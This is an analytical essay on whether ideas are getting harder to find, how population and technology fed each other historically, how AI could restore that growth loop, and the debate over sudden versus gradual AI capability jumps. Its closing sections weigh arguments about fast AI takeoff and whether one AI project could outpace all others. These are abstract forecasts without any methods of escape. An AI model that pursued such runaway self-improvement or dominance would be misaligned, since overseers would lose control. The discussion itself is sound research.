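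The critics' standard is φ = 0 in the idea production function. Bloom and colleagues chose φ = 1 as theirs because they wanted to test growth models in which a fixed number of researchers produces steady percentage growth. They concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

Measuring absolute rather than proportional gains reverses the conclusion for chips. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor density rose about three-million-fold and research effort rose 18-fold, so each researcher now adds more than 100,000 times as many transistors to a chip per year. The choice of measure matters much less for the economy as a whole. At growth of 1.5 per cent a year, technology roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, so a researcher's annual contribution still fell by a factor of about 14 in absolute terms.

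Another objection is that progress comes mainly from new kinds of technology, so diminishing returns within each one matter little. Clancy cites Guzey and Rischel (2021), who argue that people invented cars instead of breeding faster horses. But the medical figures cover successive kinds of treatment, from chemotherapy to gene therapy, and the national figures cover all kinds of technology. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that research productivity could still be constant for inventing new kinds of product if all the extra researchers had gone into improving existing ones. They consider this unlikely in a growing economy, since companies would have little reason to avoid the more productive kind of research.

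### Easy finds and the burden of knowledge

The simplest explanation is that researchers make the easy discoveries first. This fits Kortum's model, in which new techniques are less likely to beat existing ones as the existing ones improve. It also fits the history of many individual fields. *The Life Cycle of Ideas* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) sorted 300,000 economics articles from 1950 to 2020 into 90 topics and found that a typical topic's share of new articles rose, peaked and then declined.

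Economics as a whole kept growing even as individual topics were exhausted, with new combinations of topics replacing old ones. The number of articles grew by 3.2 per cent a year and the number of authors by 4.7 per cent, a gap that Aghion and colleagues attribute partly to authors publishing more of their work in other journals. A count of articles can't show whether economists were still learning as much from each one.

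A second explanation is that researchers spend more and more time learning what is already known. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the idea production function) called this the burden of knowledge in 2009. He found that inventors were getting their first patents at older ages and that research teams had grown. In Relihan's *New ideas are getting harder to find*, John Van Reenen, one of Bloom's co-authors, describes specialisation as the usual way round the problem, but suggests that the difficulty of bringing specialists and their ideas together could also slow research.

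Longer training can't explain much of the decline directly. Someone who starts research at 35 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses a quarter of a career. If teams also had to be twice as large to produce the same result, output per researcher would fall by a factor of 2.7, far short of 41. The burden of knowledge could explain more if specialists also miss discoveries that someone with broader knowledge would make. Nobody has measured that loss. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) notes that Benjamin Jones connected age and team size to economic growth only through a model.

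Both explanations treat the difficulty as part of discovery itself, but others attribute it to institutions. Clancy lists companies' retreat from basic science, an ageing scientific workforce and the pressure on scientists to collect citations. Bloom and colleagues add that established companies may do more research to defend their market position, which could protect profits without improving technology.

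### Patents per dollar of research

Fort and colleagues object that Bloom and colleagues observed only research and growth, not ideas. Because growth had not kept up with research, Bloom and colleagues inferred that ideas had become scarcer. Fort and colleagues asked separately whether research still produces ideas and whether ideas still produce growth. They used patents to measure ideas and built a panel of US companies from 1977 to 2021.

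Patents per dollar of research spending, adjusted for inflation, rose by about 50 per cent. The ratio fell among companies listed on the stock market, the group Bloom and colleagues had studied, but these companies became less representative over the period as their share of US patents dropped from 63 to 55 per cent.

The deflators also differ, but this can't explain the disagreement. Fort and colleagues adjusted research spending for consumer prices instead of graduates' wages. Where wages rise faster than prices, this makes research effort appear to grow more and patents per unit of effort appear to grow less, which biases the result against their conclusion.

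Fort and colleagues next compared each company with itself over time. A company that doubled its research spending could expect about 20 per cent more patents in the late 1970s and about 39 per cent more by the 2010s. These are correlations, and a good year might lead a company both to spend more and to invent more. They point out that this bias would have to keep growing to produce the upward trend.

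They also checked whether patenting had fallen after allowing for changes in research. They made 18 comparisons, using different measures of patents and research, and found a clear fall in only two. However, one of those two is the most direct, since it compares patents granted with research spending. The evidence that patents have not become harder to obtain is therefore good but not uniform.

To answer the second question, Fort and colleagues compared growth in each company's stock of patents with growth in its sales per worker. In the late 1970s, an extra 10 percentage points of patent growth over five years was associated with an extra 1.2 points of growth in sales per worker. By 2012–2017, that figure had risen to 3.7 points. In a similar analysis of total sales, patents accounted for 19 of the 70 percentage points of growth at patenting companies between 1977 and 2017.

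The decline was in the growth that neither patents nor changes in employment could explain. This unexplained part added 8 points in 2002–2007, then subtracted 3 points in the next five years and 1 point in the five after that. The second period includes the financial crisis, so some of the fall may have nothing to do with technology.

This unexplained growth also includes what companies gain from other companies' ideas. Because ideas can spread widely, those gains may make up most of an idea's value to the economy. If new ideas had become less useful to everyone except their owners, unexplained growth could fall even while the link between a company's own patents and its growth stayed strong. Fort and colleagues suggest weaker spillovers as a possible cause. Their results therefore point to a problem that arises after patenting, but they don't rule out a change in the ideas themselves.

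### Whether a patent is a constant unit of ideas

Research spending nearly tripled over the period, and patents per dollar rose by half, which implies about four times as many patents a year. The growth rate of sales per worker stayed roughly flat. If patents measure ideas, each idea is now associated with about a quarter as much percentage growth as in the 1970s.

Jones's model of recipes predicts something like this, because each improvement is a smaller percentage gain than the last. In that case, ideas would be no harder to find, as Fort and colleagues argue, but exponential growth would be harder to achieve, as Bloom and colleagues argue.

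Part of the explanation could be that a company with 100 patents has to add only ten to increase its stock by 10 per cent, while a company with 1,000 has to add 100. Fort and colleagues' growth estimates depend on the percentage increase, so more patents a year need not predict faster growth. But this can't be the whole explanation, because they also find that the total US patent stock grew faster in percentage terms over the period.

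The contents of patents have changed as well. Manufacturers' share of patents fell from more than 70 per cent in the 1970s to 30 per cent by the 2010s, with companies in wholesale, management and professional services making up much of the difference. It is hard to say how many software patents equal one patent for a machine tool. Companies can also keep inventions secret, or file patents mainly to obstruct competitors.

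Fort and colleagues tried to allow for quality by counting "breakthrough" patents and citations from other companies. A patent counts as a breakthrough if it ranks in the top 5 per cent for having text that differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Patents for elevators, typewriters and frozen foods all qualified. Breakthroughs per research dollar surged during the computer and internet boom, then fell back, but ended the period above their starting level. This is evidence that companies were not simply filing more trivial patents. But the measure captures influence on later patents, and a patent can influence many others in a field that adds little to productivity.

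### Markets and rivals

Tadepalli, in the magazine Asterisk, uses an earlier version of Fort and colleagues' results to argue that markets have become worse at turning inventions into growth. For example, a plant breeder might develop better seeds every year, but yields would stagnate if farmers didn't buy them.

A country's productivity depends on how productive each company is and how much of the market each has. Suppose two companies have the same number of workers, and one produces 100 units per worker and the other 200. If the better company's share of the workers rises to 70 per cent, average output per worker rises from 150 to 170 without any new idea. Tadepalli cites research by Decker and colleagues on US companies, which found that the typical company's productivity kept growing at its earlier rate while less productive companies gained market share. Akcigit and Ates attribute most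 of the related loss of business dynamism to lagging companies no longer catching up with the leaders. The cause is uncertain, and Tadepalli mentions market power, regulation and poor access to finance as possible causes.

This plausibly explains why growth has slowed in recent decades, but it is much less convincing as an explanation for the whole decline in research productivity. Growth has slowed by less than half since the 1930s, so the explanation would also have to account for why a 23-fold increase in research didn't speed it up. Research productivity also fell 18-fold in increasing the number of transistors on a chip, which doesn't depend on whether the most productive company wins customers.

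Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The rising returns to R&D*, offer a different explanation, based on US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018. They find that an extra dollar of research raises a company's output by much more than it used to. But rivals' research has also become more effective, so the company's inventions go out of date sooner. For example, if a company spends $1 million a year on research and its accumulated research loses 15 per cent of its value each year, that value eventually levels off at about $6.7 million. If the loss is 25 per cent a year, it levels off at only $4 million.

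Higher returns to companies don't necessarily mean higher returns to society. When a better product takes customers from an older one, the inventor gains all of those sales, but buyers gain only the improvement. Research could therefore become more profitable for companies even as each product improved on the last by a smaller percentage. Ando and colleagues have good evidence against the claim that research has stopped paying off for companies, but Bloom and colleagues make a stronger claim.

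### Disruptive papers and patents

Counting scientific papers is another way to measure the production of ideas without relying on economic growth. According to Clancy, the number of papers per author was stable for most of the twentieth century and has risen slightly since. But papers vary enormously in what they contribute. Before the 1970s, nearly 90 per cent of science Nobel prizes went to discoveries published in the previous 20 years, and that share has since fallen to about half. This could mean that recent discoveries are less important, or that committees have a longer queue of older ones to honour.

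The best-known evidence comes from Park and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that papers and patents had become steadily less disruptive. A paper scores high on their measure if later authors cite it without citing the earlier work it built on, which suggests that it has replaced that work. It scores low if they cite both, because it has then added to the existing line of research.

Critics argue that artefacts in the data produce the decline. A paper with no references in the database gets the maximum score of 1, because no later paper can be counted as citing its references. Older records are more likely to lack references. If papers with complete records always score 0.1, and the proportion with no recorded references falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the average score drops from 0.19 to about 0.12 even though science has not changed.

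Even a real decline in the average disruptiveness of papers wouldn't show that fewer disruptive papers were being published. If their number stayed the same while scientists published ten times as many ordinary papers, the average would still fall. There would be fewer disruptive papers per scientist, but major discoveries would not be arriving more slowly.

Clancy also reports a measure that does not rely on citations. Milojević counted the distinct phrases in equal-sized samples of paper titles, as a rough guide to how many concepts scientists were working on. The number grew from 1900 until about 2005 and then began to fall. So the case for a recent slowdown in science doesn't depend only on the disruption score, but each measure is a weak proxy for the value of new knowledge.

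### If research labour became abundant

Several of these claims are compatible. Clancy says nearly all the evidence shows that steady percentage growth has required more and more research. At the same time, companies can still get as many patents per research dollar as before, and markets may have become worse at rewarding the best inventions. The dispute is over how much each cause contributes, and the causes have different implications for a world with far more researchers, human or artificial.

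Even if the easiest ideas are found first, more researchers would still speed up progress. With φ at −2.4, ten times as many researchers would eventually make technology about twice as advanced as it would otherwise have been, which equals about 45 years of growth at 1.5 per cent. For chips, where φ is 0.8, the same increase would eventually raise density 100,000-fold, if physics allowed it. Both are one-off gains unless the number of researchers keeps multiplying. Research productivity would fall as technology advanced, so it can fall even while progress is unusually fast.

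Every additional human researcher bears the burden of knowledge, but copies of a trained AI system would not. If this growing burden helps keep φ low, removing it would raise φ and so raise long-run growth. For example, if φ rose from −2.4 to 0, research effort growing by 4.3 per cent a year would eventually produce annual growth of 4.3 per cent instead of 1.3 per cent.

Laboratory equipment could also be the scarce input. Fort and colleagues mention recent models in which researchers and equipment complement each other, so ideas become harder to find when equipment falls behind. Adding researchers would then achieve little without more equipment. In another model they cite, research productivity falls because research draws in people less suited to it. Abundant labour would help in that case if the new researchers were as capable as the best existing ones.

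If the main obstacle is the market, a large increase in research could produce many more patents and little extra growth. Farmers would still have to adopt the better seeds, and productive companies would still have to win customers from established ones. In the rivalry Ando and colleagues describe, each company's extra research would also make its competitors' inventions obsolete sooner. Companies could therefore all spend much more on research without any of them getting further ahead.

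## How population and ideas fed each other over the long run

If ideas become harder to find, progress takes more and more people. For most of history, earlier ideas made that population growth possible. When someone bred a better grain, for example, the same fields could feed more people, and the larger population contained more people who might invent something. In Henrich's model, a larger population would also have been better at keeping the skills it already had. While this loop lasted, population and technology could both grow faster than exponentially, even if each idea was harder to find than the one before.

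### Why the loop accelerates

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gives a short derivation. Suppose output, which is mostly food, is

Y = A · P^(1 − s)

Output per person is A / P^s, where A is technology, P is population, and s measures how much the fixed supply of land matters. Output per person falls as the population grows because each extra worker on the same land adds less. Kremer then follows Thomas Malthus in assuming that when people have more than they need to get by, the population grows until output per person falls back to its old level. P^s therefore rises in proportion to A, which makes P proportional to A^(1/s). Kremer considers one-third to be a generous value for s. At that value, doubling technology supports eight times as many people.

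If everyone is a potential inventor, P replaces L in the idea production function. The growth rate of population is then proportional to

P^(λ − s(1 − φ))

When this exponent is positive, a larger population grows by a higher percentage each year. The table shows what happens to technology if λ is 1 and s is a third.

| φ | Each doubling of technology compared with the last, fixed population | The same, when population grows with output |
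|---|---|---|
| 1 | the same time | an eighth of the time |
| 0 | twice as long | a quarter of the time |
| −1 | 4 times as long | half the time |
| −2 | 8 times as long | the same time |
| −3 | 16 times as long | twice as long |

With φ = −1, for example, a fixed population would need four times as long for the next doubling as for the last. But eight times as many people are now looking for ideas, so it takes half as long as the last.

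Growth therefore accelerates for any φ above −2. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of −2.4 for the modern US economy is slightly below this threshold, but the threshold depends heavily on land's share. Kremer also considers a land share of 0.1, for an economy in which capital is a separate input, and this lowers the threshold to −9.

### A million years of population

Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population since 1 million BC. Each growth rate below is the average from that date to the next in his series, and the last column shows how long the population would take to double at that rate.

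| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 230,000 years |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 15,000 years |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 1,200 years |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 280 years |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 120 years |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 83 years |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 34 years |

Population grew faster than exponentially, so its doubling time shortened. The growth rate was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. Kremer's four estimates of the exponent in the formula above ranged from 0.9 to 1.4, which means the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to population.

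Technology probably did not speed up by itself, independently of population. Kremer calculates that for it to have done so, φ, the exponent on existing technology in his growth equation, would have to be about 4. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so a φ of 4 would have made it grow eight times as fast, which did not happen.

### Regions that rising seas cut off

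Around 10,000 BC, melting ice flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. Kremer used the separation as a natural experiment. If the regions began with similar technology and similar population densities, the largest region had the most inventors and should have advanced furthest by 1500, when contact resumed.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's prediction |
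|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 | fitted to match |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians had the small toolkit that Henrich tried to explain. The last inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer puts the probability of this order arising by chance at 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

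Those odds are stronger evidence against luck than against other causes. A large land mass also has more kinds of wild plants and animals to domesticate, which would help its people even if the number of inventors made no difference. The numerical fit is also mixed. Kremer's predicted population density for the Americas is less than a sixth of the actual figure, and to match the Old World he had to assume that growth responds to population about six times as strongly as it does in the world population series.

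### Roodman's projection of infinite output

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, extended the analysis from population to the value of everything the world produces. His main series begins in 10,000 BC with $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 a year, and ends in 2019 with about $74 trillion. In his model, the growth rate of output y has three parts:

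growth rate = s · y^B + δ + random shock

Here s is a constant that reflects reinvestment, and δ is a steady gain or loss such as depreciation. B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. Growth is exponential if B is zero and accelerates if B is positive. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the first part of the growth rate by 46 per cent.

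Earlier researchers had mostly fitted a smooth curve and treated departures from it as errors. In Roodman's model, a shock changes everything that follows, just as a plague might delay an invention by centuries. When he simulated history repeatedly from the same starting point, growth exploded by 3000 BC in one run and had still not done so by AD 5000 in others. The historical series stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

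Starting from 2019, Roodman's fitted model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, plus or minus 16 years, and a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that output never becomes infinite. Roodman had hoped that the model's randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable.

He does not believe this forecast. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he worked for, he points out that the equations let ideas arrive in infinitely small steps and spread instantly, while real inventions take time to adopt. They also leave out natural resources, and when he added a stock of these that economic activity uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest and could grow enormously or shrink.

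His own checks also show a pattern in the model's errors, which would be random if the model were right. When the model is fitted only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 is at the 95th percentile of its projections. In similar tests, output in 1870 and 1913 is above the 90th percentile, while growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts.

### Hanson's eras

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed a less smooth history in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). The paper models world output as a combination of three economies, each of which grows exponentially at its own rate. Each faster economy starts as a small part of the whole and eventually dominates it.

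| Era | Doubling time of output | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Actual output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. In his model, this was because the industrial transition was still under way. The model's average error was 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best single accelerating curve, but the model has eight adjustable numbers, while an accelerating curve needs only two or three.

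If growth sped up as much in the next era as it did in earlier ones, output would double every one to three weeks. This estimate relies on very few past transitions, and the same reasoning wrongly implied that the new era should have begun in 1976 or 1996.

Roodman notes that growth through a series of eras would also reach infinity if each era were much shorter and faster-growing than the last. Hanson thought it unreasonable to expect an endless series, but he thought one more era was plausible.

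### Poor data and rival causes

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, disputes the claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy until the twentieth century, partly because the data are unreliable. Nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BC, and even in the 1970s some estimates of China's population at the time differed by as much as 15 per cent.

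Kremer argues that random errors in population estimates make it harder to find his pattern of larger populations growing faster. If an estimate is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, so a small population appears to grow quickly. But errors at a few important dates can still change the result. His main source puts world population at 170 million in the year 1, which implies average growth of 0.037 per cent a year over the previous 10,000 years and 0.073 per cent over the next 1,600. The demographer John Durand's estimate for the year 1, which Kremer prints in an appendix, is 300 million. With that figure, growth slowed from an average of about 0.043 per cent a year before the year 1 to 0.035 per cent from then until 1500.

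The speed-up of the last few centuries is much less doubtful and appears in all four sets of estimates that Kremer used. Garfinkel suspects that it drives the whole result. In the comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, he reports fitting an equation like Roodman's to population before 1700. The exponent was between about −0.2 and 0.5, which is compatible with plain exponential growth, though he adds that the data are too poor to settle much. Roodman replied that Garfinkel was mainly testing whether the exponent is 1, but any positive exponent makes the growth rate rise over time.

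The evidence is therefore firmest for two big increases in growth, one around the start of farming and one around the start of industry. Garfinkel thinks such different economies may have grown for different reasons. Farmers could accumulate tools and draught animals, but wandering foragers could not. Industrial societies had fossil fuels, organised research and better financial and political institutions. Population also explains little about why some modern countries grow much faster than others, whereas bad institutions can hold a country back for decades. Garfinkel cites the historian Robert Allen's account of England, in which trade raised wages and cheap coal then made it profitable to replace workers with machines.

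These explanations have problems. Garfinkel acknowledges that coal mattered little before the nineteenth century, but growth had already picked up by 1800. Another commenter objected that a long list of causes can explain a sudden change only if the causes all changed at around the same time. Garfinkel answered that they apparently did, within a few centuries, and that historians link many of them. Kremer accepts that institutions affect how much each person invents, but expects the differences to average out over very long periods unless they are related to population.

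Later work on productivity gives some support to the idea of distinct eras of growth. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity rises by constant amounts, not constant percentages, and that the amounts increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, also favour constant amounts. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, a response to Garfinkel, still considers the older data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with the loop.

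Garfinkel considers smooth acceleration and distinct eras about equally plausible. If the eras had separate causes, the size of today's economy is little help in predicting when growth will next speed up, and a forecast has to identify a specific new cause.

### How falling birth rates broke the loop

Kremer's simple model assumes that population adjusts to output immediately, but there is a limit to how fast families can grow. As technology advanced more quickly, output began to grow faster than population, and people became richer. Above a certain income, they had fewer children. Kremer mentions several possible reasons, including more education and higher wages, which increase the income parents give up when they spend time raising a child.

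The average woman had about five children in the early 1950s and about 2.5 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures that Roodman cites. World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since halved. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated the earlier trend and announced, presumably in jest, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

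New ideas still raise output, and some of that output pays for research, but higher output no longer makes the population grow faster. Countries can move a larger share of their workers into research, as the United States has done since the 1930s, but that share can't rise forever. Even in the United Nations' high projection from 2019, population growth falls to 0.7 per cent a year by 2100. If research effort grew at that rate and φ were −2.4, technology would eventually grow by only about 0.2 per cent a year.

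### How AI could close it again

Aghion, Jones and Jones argue that AI able to do research could restore the loop, because output can be used to build more machines. Extra output would again bring extra researchers, even if people had few children. Building a machine also doesn't take the two decades needed to raise a human researcher.

The strength of the new loop would depend on how much work the machines can do. Suppose they do all the research, while people are still needed for other work and their number stays constant. If capital has its usual share of about a third in production and investment keeps pace with output, doubling the level of technology eventually gives 2.8 times as much output and 2.8 times as many machines. In the farming example, the same doubling gave eight times as many people. Growth now accelerates only if φ is above −0.5. With φ at −2.4, each doubling of technology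 would take nearly four times as long as the last, compared with eleven times as long if the number of researchers were fixed.

If machines could do all the other work as well, output would rise in proportion to their number. Every improvement in technology would then let them build more machines at a faster percentage rate, and growth would accelerate however negative φ was, until energy or materials ran short. (This loop is broader than self-sustaining acceleration, which holds computing power constant.)

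Roodman finds something similar in a model where output pays for people, skills, equipment and research. With his example values, growth can explode as long as the exponent that corresponds to φ is above −9, and he estimates it at about −3 for the United States. His exponent isn't directly comparable to φ, because he measures research effort by spending adjusted for consumer prices. His result also requires extra output to increase the supply of labour, which no longer happens because richer people have fewer children. A model like this would describe the economy again only if AI replaced people in most kinds of work, not just research.

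## What human cultural evolution implies for a sudden AI advance

If AI replaces people in most kinds of work, its abilities might rise gradually or in a sudden jump. The precedent usually cited for a jump is the rise of humans. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated several million years ago, and a human brain is now three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's. Chimpanzees can crack nuts with stones, but people live on every continent and have walked on the Moon, so the gap in abilities is much larger than the difference in brain size.

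Whether AI could repeat this pattern depends on why human power rose. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about it in blog posts in 2008 and in person in 2011. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected both exchanges in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* ("foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself extremely fast). The AI researcher Paul Christiano took over Hanson's side in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, added an argument about culture. (A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in AI capabilities.)

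| Argument | Why human power rose | Premise about AI | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (Yudkowsky) | a small gain in general intelligence crossed a threshold | AI systems may cross a similar one | a small improvement could bring a sudden advance |
| Culture (Pope, and in part Hanson) | people began to keep and build on what others had learned | AI systems already learn from that knowledge | no jump of the same size awaits |
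| Selection (Christiano) | natural selection had not favoured the abilities that culture needs | developers select for usefulness all along | usefulness should rise fairly smoothly |

A smooth advance can still be very fast. Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, points out that Christiano expects much faster progress than anyone with a mainstream view does. The dispute is about whether people could foresee the advance from the trend.

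### A threshold in intelligence

Yudkowsky observes that four chimpanzees can't compete with one person, although by his figures their brains together are as large as a human one. He guesses that one improvement led to another. Apes that got better at modelling each other may have got better at modelling themselves, which may have helped language to evolve, and language gave an advantage to those who could outwit others.

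He also compares the process to a chain reaction. In the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, each fission caused 1.0006 further fissions on average, and the reaction doubled in intensity every two minutes. If the average had been 0.9994, the reaction would have died out. Recombination can have a similar threshold, as in the example where a society with 40 ideas soon ran out of new ones but a society with 100 began to accumulate them rapidly.

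The comparison with four chimpanzees doesn't isolate the effect of the brain, because the person also has language, tools and years of schooling. A person who grew up without any of these would do much worse. Chimpanzees do about as well as toddlers on tests of understanding objects and quantities, but they are much worse at learning from others. Hanson therefore asks how much of a thinker's usefulness comes from general ability and how much from knowing many particular things. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he believes that language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain, and that evidence of important differences in brain architecture between humans and other primates could change his mind.

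Some difference in the brain must still have come first, since chimpanzees that live among people don't learn to read or farm, so a threshold in the ability to learn from others is plausible. But crossing it did not bring power quickly by human standards. Stone tools became much more complex after about 600,000 years ago, yet only about four million people were alive in 10,000 BC. Farming, writing and industry all came later, without a comparable change in the brain. If there was a threshold, crossing it began a long cultural accumulation, which produced most of humanity's power.

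Early AI research offers a small test of whether knowledge or the ability to improve matters more. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko could modify itself, but it soon stopped improving. Lenat concluded that it knew too little, and Hanson agrees. Yudkowsky replies that Lenat then spent many years adding knowledge to another system, Cyc, which did not take off either. Modern language models combine a general learning method with far more recorded knowledge than anyone could enter by hand, so their success doesn't settle whether the earlier systems lacked knowledge or a general way to learn.

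### A bottleneck in passing on knowledge

Pope argues that humans pulled ahead of other animals because they pass on more of what they learn. He assumes that a brain makes two small adjustments per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. In that time, natural selection adjusts a species' genes once. When most animals die, nearly everything they learned is lost. If people pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture accumulates about 100,000 times as fast as genes change.

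Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. They put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result, rather than training millions of tiny models and deleting them after each small change to the design. They usually train each new model from scratch, but with much more computing power than the last. If each model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used only about 11 per cent as much as the newest, so even perfect reuse of their training would save little computing power.

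The figure of 100,000 describes how fast culture could accumulate, but the simplest stone tools hardly changed for 1.5 million years, even though their makers could probably learn from each other. Pope also writes that genes are the only way other animals can pass on information. This is too strong, since whales pass on songs and leafcutter ants pass on their fungus. If animals could already pass on a little without genes, and passing on more would have been so valuable, it is puzzling that apes did not evolve to do so. Perhaps culture is of little use until other mental abilities are in place, but that explanation again relies on a threshold.

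Pope concludes that forecasts of AI progress should ignore evolution, provided we understand what caused the sudden human advance and AI development lacks that cause. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. Pope's condition is reasonable, but nobody has met it, because researchers still disagree about whether planning, copying or social life did most to make human culture open-ended.

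AI systems may also have a bottleneck in retaining what they learn. The numbers that store a language model's knowledge normally don't change during a conversation, so the model begins the next one without anything it worked out unless someone has saved it. Pope compares only the computing power developers use to train models, not what people use to run them. If models learn a lot that is useful while running and then lose it, a good way to retain it could produce a jump like the one he attributes to culture. The jump would be smaller if developers already collected the best of this work and trained new models on it.

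Pope thinks fast progress is possible by other routes. AI systems could contribute to AI research or gather new data to learn skills they lack. He expects either route to produce a smaller relative jump than culture did.

Hanson uses culture to address whether one AI project could leave all others behind. Chimpanzees couldn't acquire the genes behind human abilities, so those abilities spread only as humans spread. But people can copy each other's inventions, which limits the advantage of whoever has them first. His example is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better tools for building tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team never got far ahead of everyone else, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argues that it didn't pull ahead because useful tools require thousands of small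 insights from a large community.

Yudkowsky answers that people can't install a better brain algorithm the way they can adopt a better computer mouse. Even if AI systems shared every improvement, people could not use those improvements themselves. Hanson's argument therefore makes it less likely that a single project would dominate, but it doesn't show that AI as a whole would advance slowly.

### What evolution and developers select for

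Christiano argues that natural selection may do little to favour an ape that is slightly better at teaching, because the benefits go mostly to its pupils. Simple changes that would have made apes much better at accumulating culture could therefore have gone unused for millions of years. When circumstances finally favoured these changes, the ability to accumulate culture rose quickly. AI developers, by contrast, try to make each system more useful than the last, so they should find such changes as soon as they become possible.

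A commenter on Ngo's post illustrates this with a physicist who studies physics for years and then learns abstract algebra to do research on relativity. Tests of the physicist's algebra alone would show a sudden leap, while tests of physics would show steady progress.

Ngo doubts both halves of the argument. He considers three explanations for why other species lack advanced culture:

- Culture is of little use to animals whose other abilities are far below the human level (40 per cent).
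- Natural selection doesn't reward cultural skills directly in such animals (45 per cent).
- Cultural skills are too complex for such animals to evolve (15 per cent).

The percentages are his rough estimates of how likely each explanation is to be the most important. Only the second clearly supports Christiano. If either of the others is right, an AI system might also improve abruptly once it had the necessary abilities.

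Copying accuracy gives some support to the first explanation. A skill that each generation has a 90 per cent chance of copying correctly survives for ten generations on average. At 95 per cent it survives for 20, and at 99 per cent for 100. A modest improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more useful. Another commenter replied that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can retain might still rise gradually. Ngo agreed, but suggested that accuracy matters more when some skills depend on others.

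He also thinks that developers may neglect crucial abilities, as evolution did. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the networks' limitations. Developers now leave most of a neural network's detailed design to an automatic training process, which they understand poorly. They may also train systems on whatever is easy to measure and hope that other abilities follow. If they overlook an idea until computing power is abundant, it could produce a much larger jump than it would have on small computers.

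Ngo gave a 50 per cent chance that simple changes would have made other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 per cent chance that developers will continually pursue all simple but powerful changes to AI. A commenter multiplied these and concluded that Christiano had only a 15 per cent chance of being right. That calculation treats the two estimates as independent. It also doesn't imply an 85 per cent chance that Yudkowsky is right, since his conclusion could be false even if this reply to his argument fails. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a sudden advance.

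Christiano's argument is most convincing when applied to AI's overall usefulness. Ngo acknowledges that people can fill in for abilities an AI system lacks, so the system can be useful long before it can do a whole job, whereas a wild animal has to do everything for itself. A particular ability could still appear suddenly, and if that ability were AI research, the effects might spread beyond it.

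### The culture overhang

The first humans who could accumulate culture had almost none to learn from, whereas an AI system with the same ability would have the whole written record. Some writers call this a culture overhang, meaning a store of existing knowledge that a system can use as soon as it can learn it.

Suppose people have recorded 1,000 units of knowledge and add 20 a year. An AI system that learned 250 units a year would catch up in a little over four years. After that it could learn only 20 units a year from people, and anything more would have to come from its own discoveries. A forecast based on its early progress would be badly wrong. Ngo noted in 2020 that language models seemed likely to run short of data relatively soon.

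Much of recorded human knowledge is also unusually easy to learn because people have turned difficult results into textbooks and shortened long calculations into formulas. Nobody has yet done this for undiscovered knowledge, so how fast a system learns old physics is a poor guide to how fast it would discover new physics.

A system that has read everything once may still not have caught up, because a better learner can get more from the same books, just as a student gets more from a second reading after learning some mathematics. If a system suddenly became able to tell good ideas from bad ones, it might benefit from much of the record at once. It could also connect fields that no single person knows in combination, but someone would still have to test the resulting ideas.

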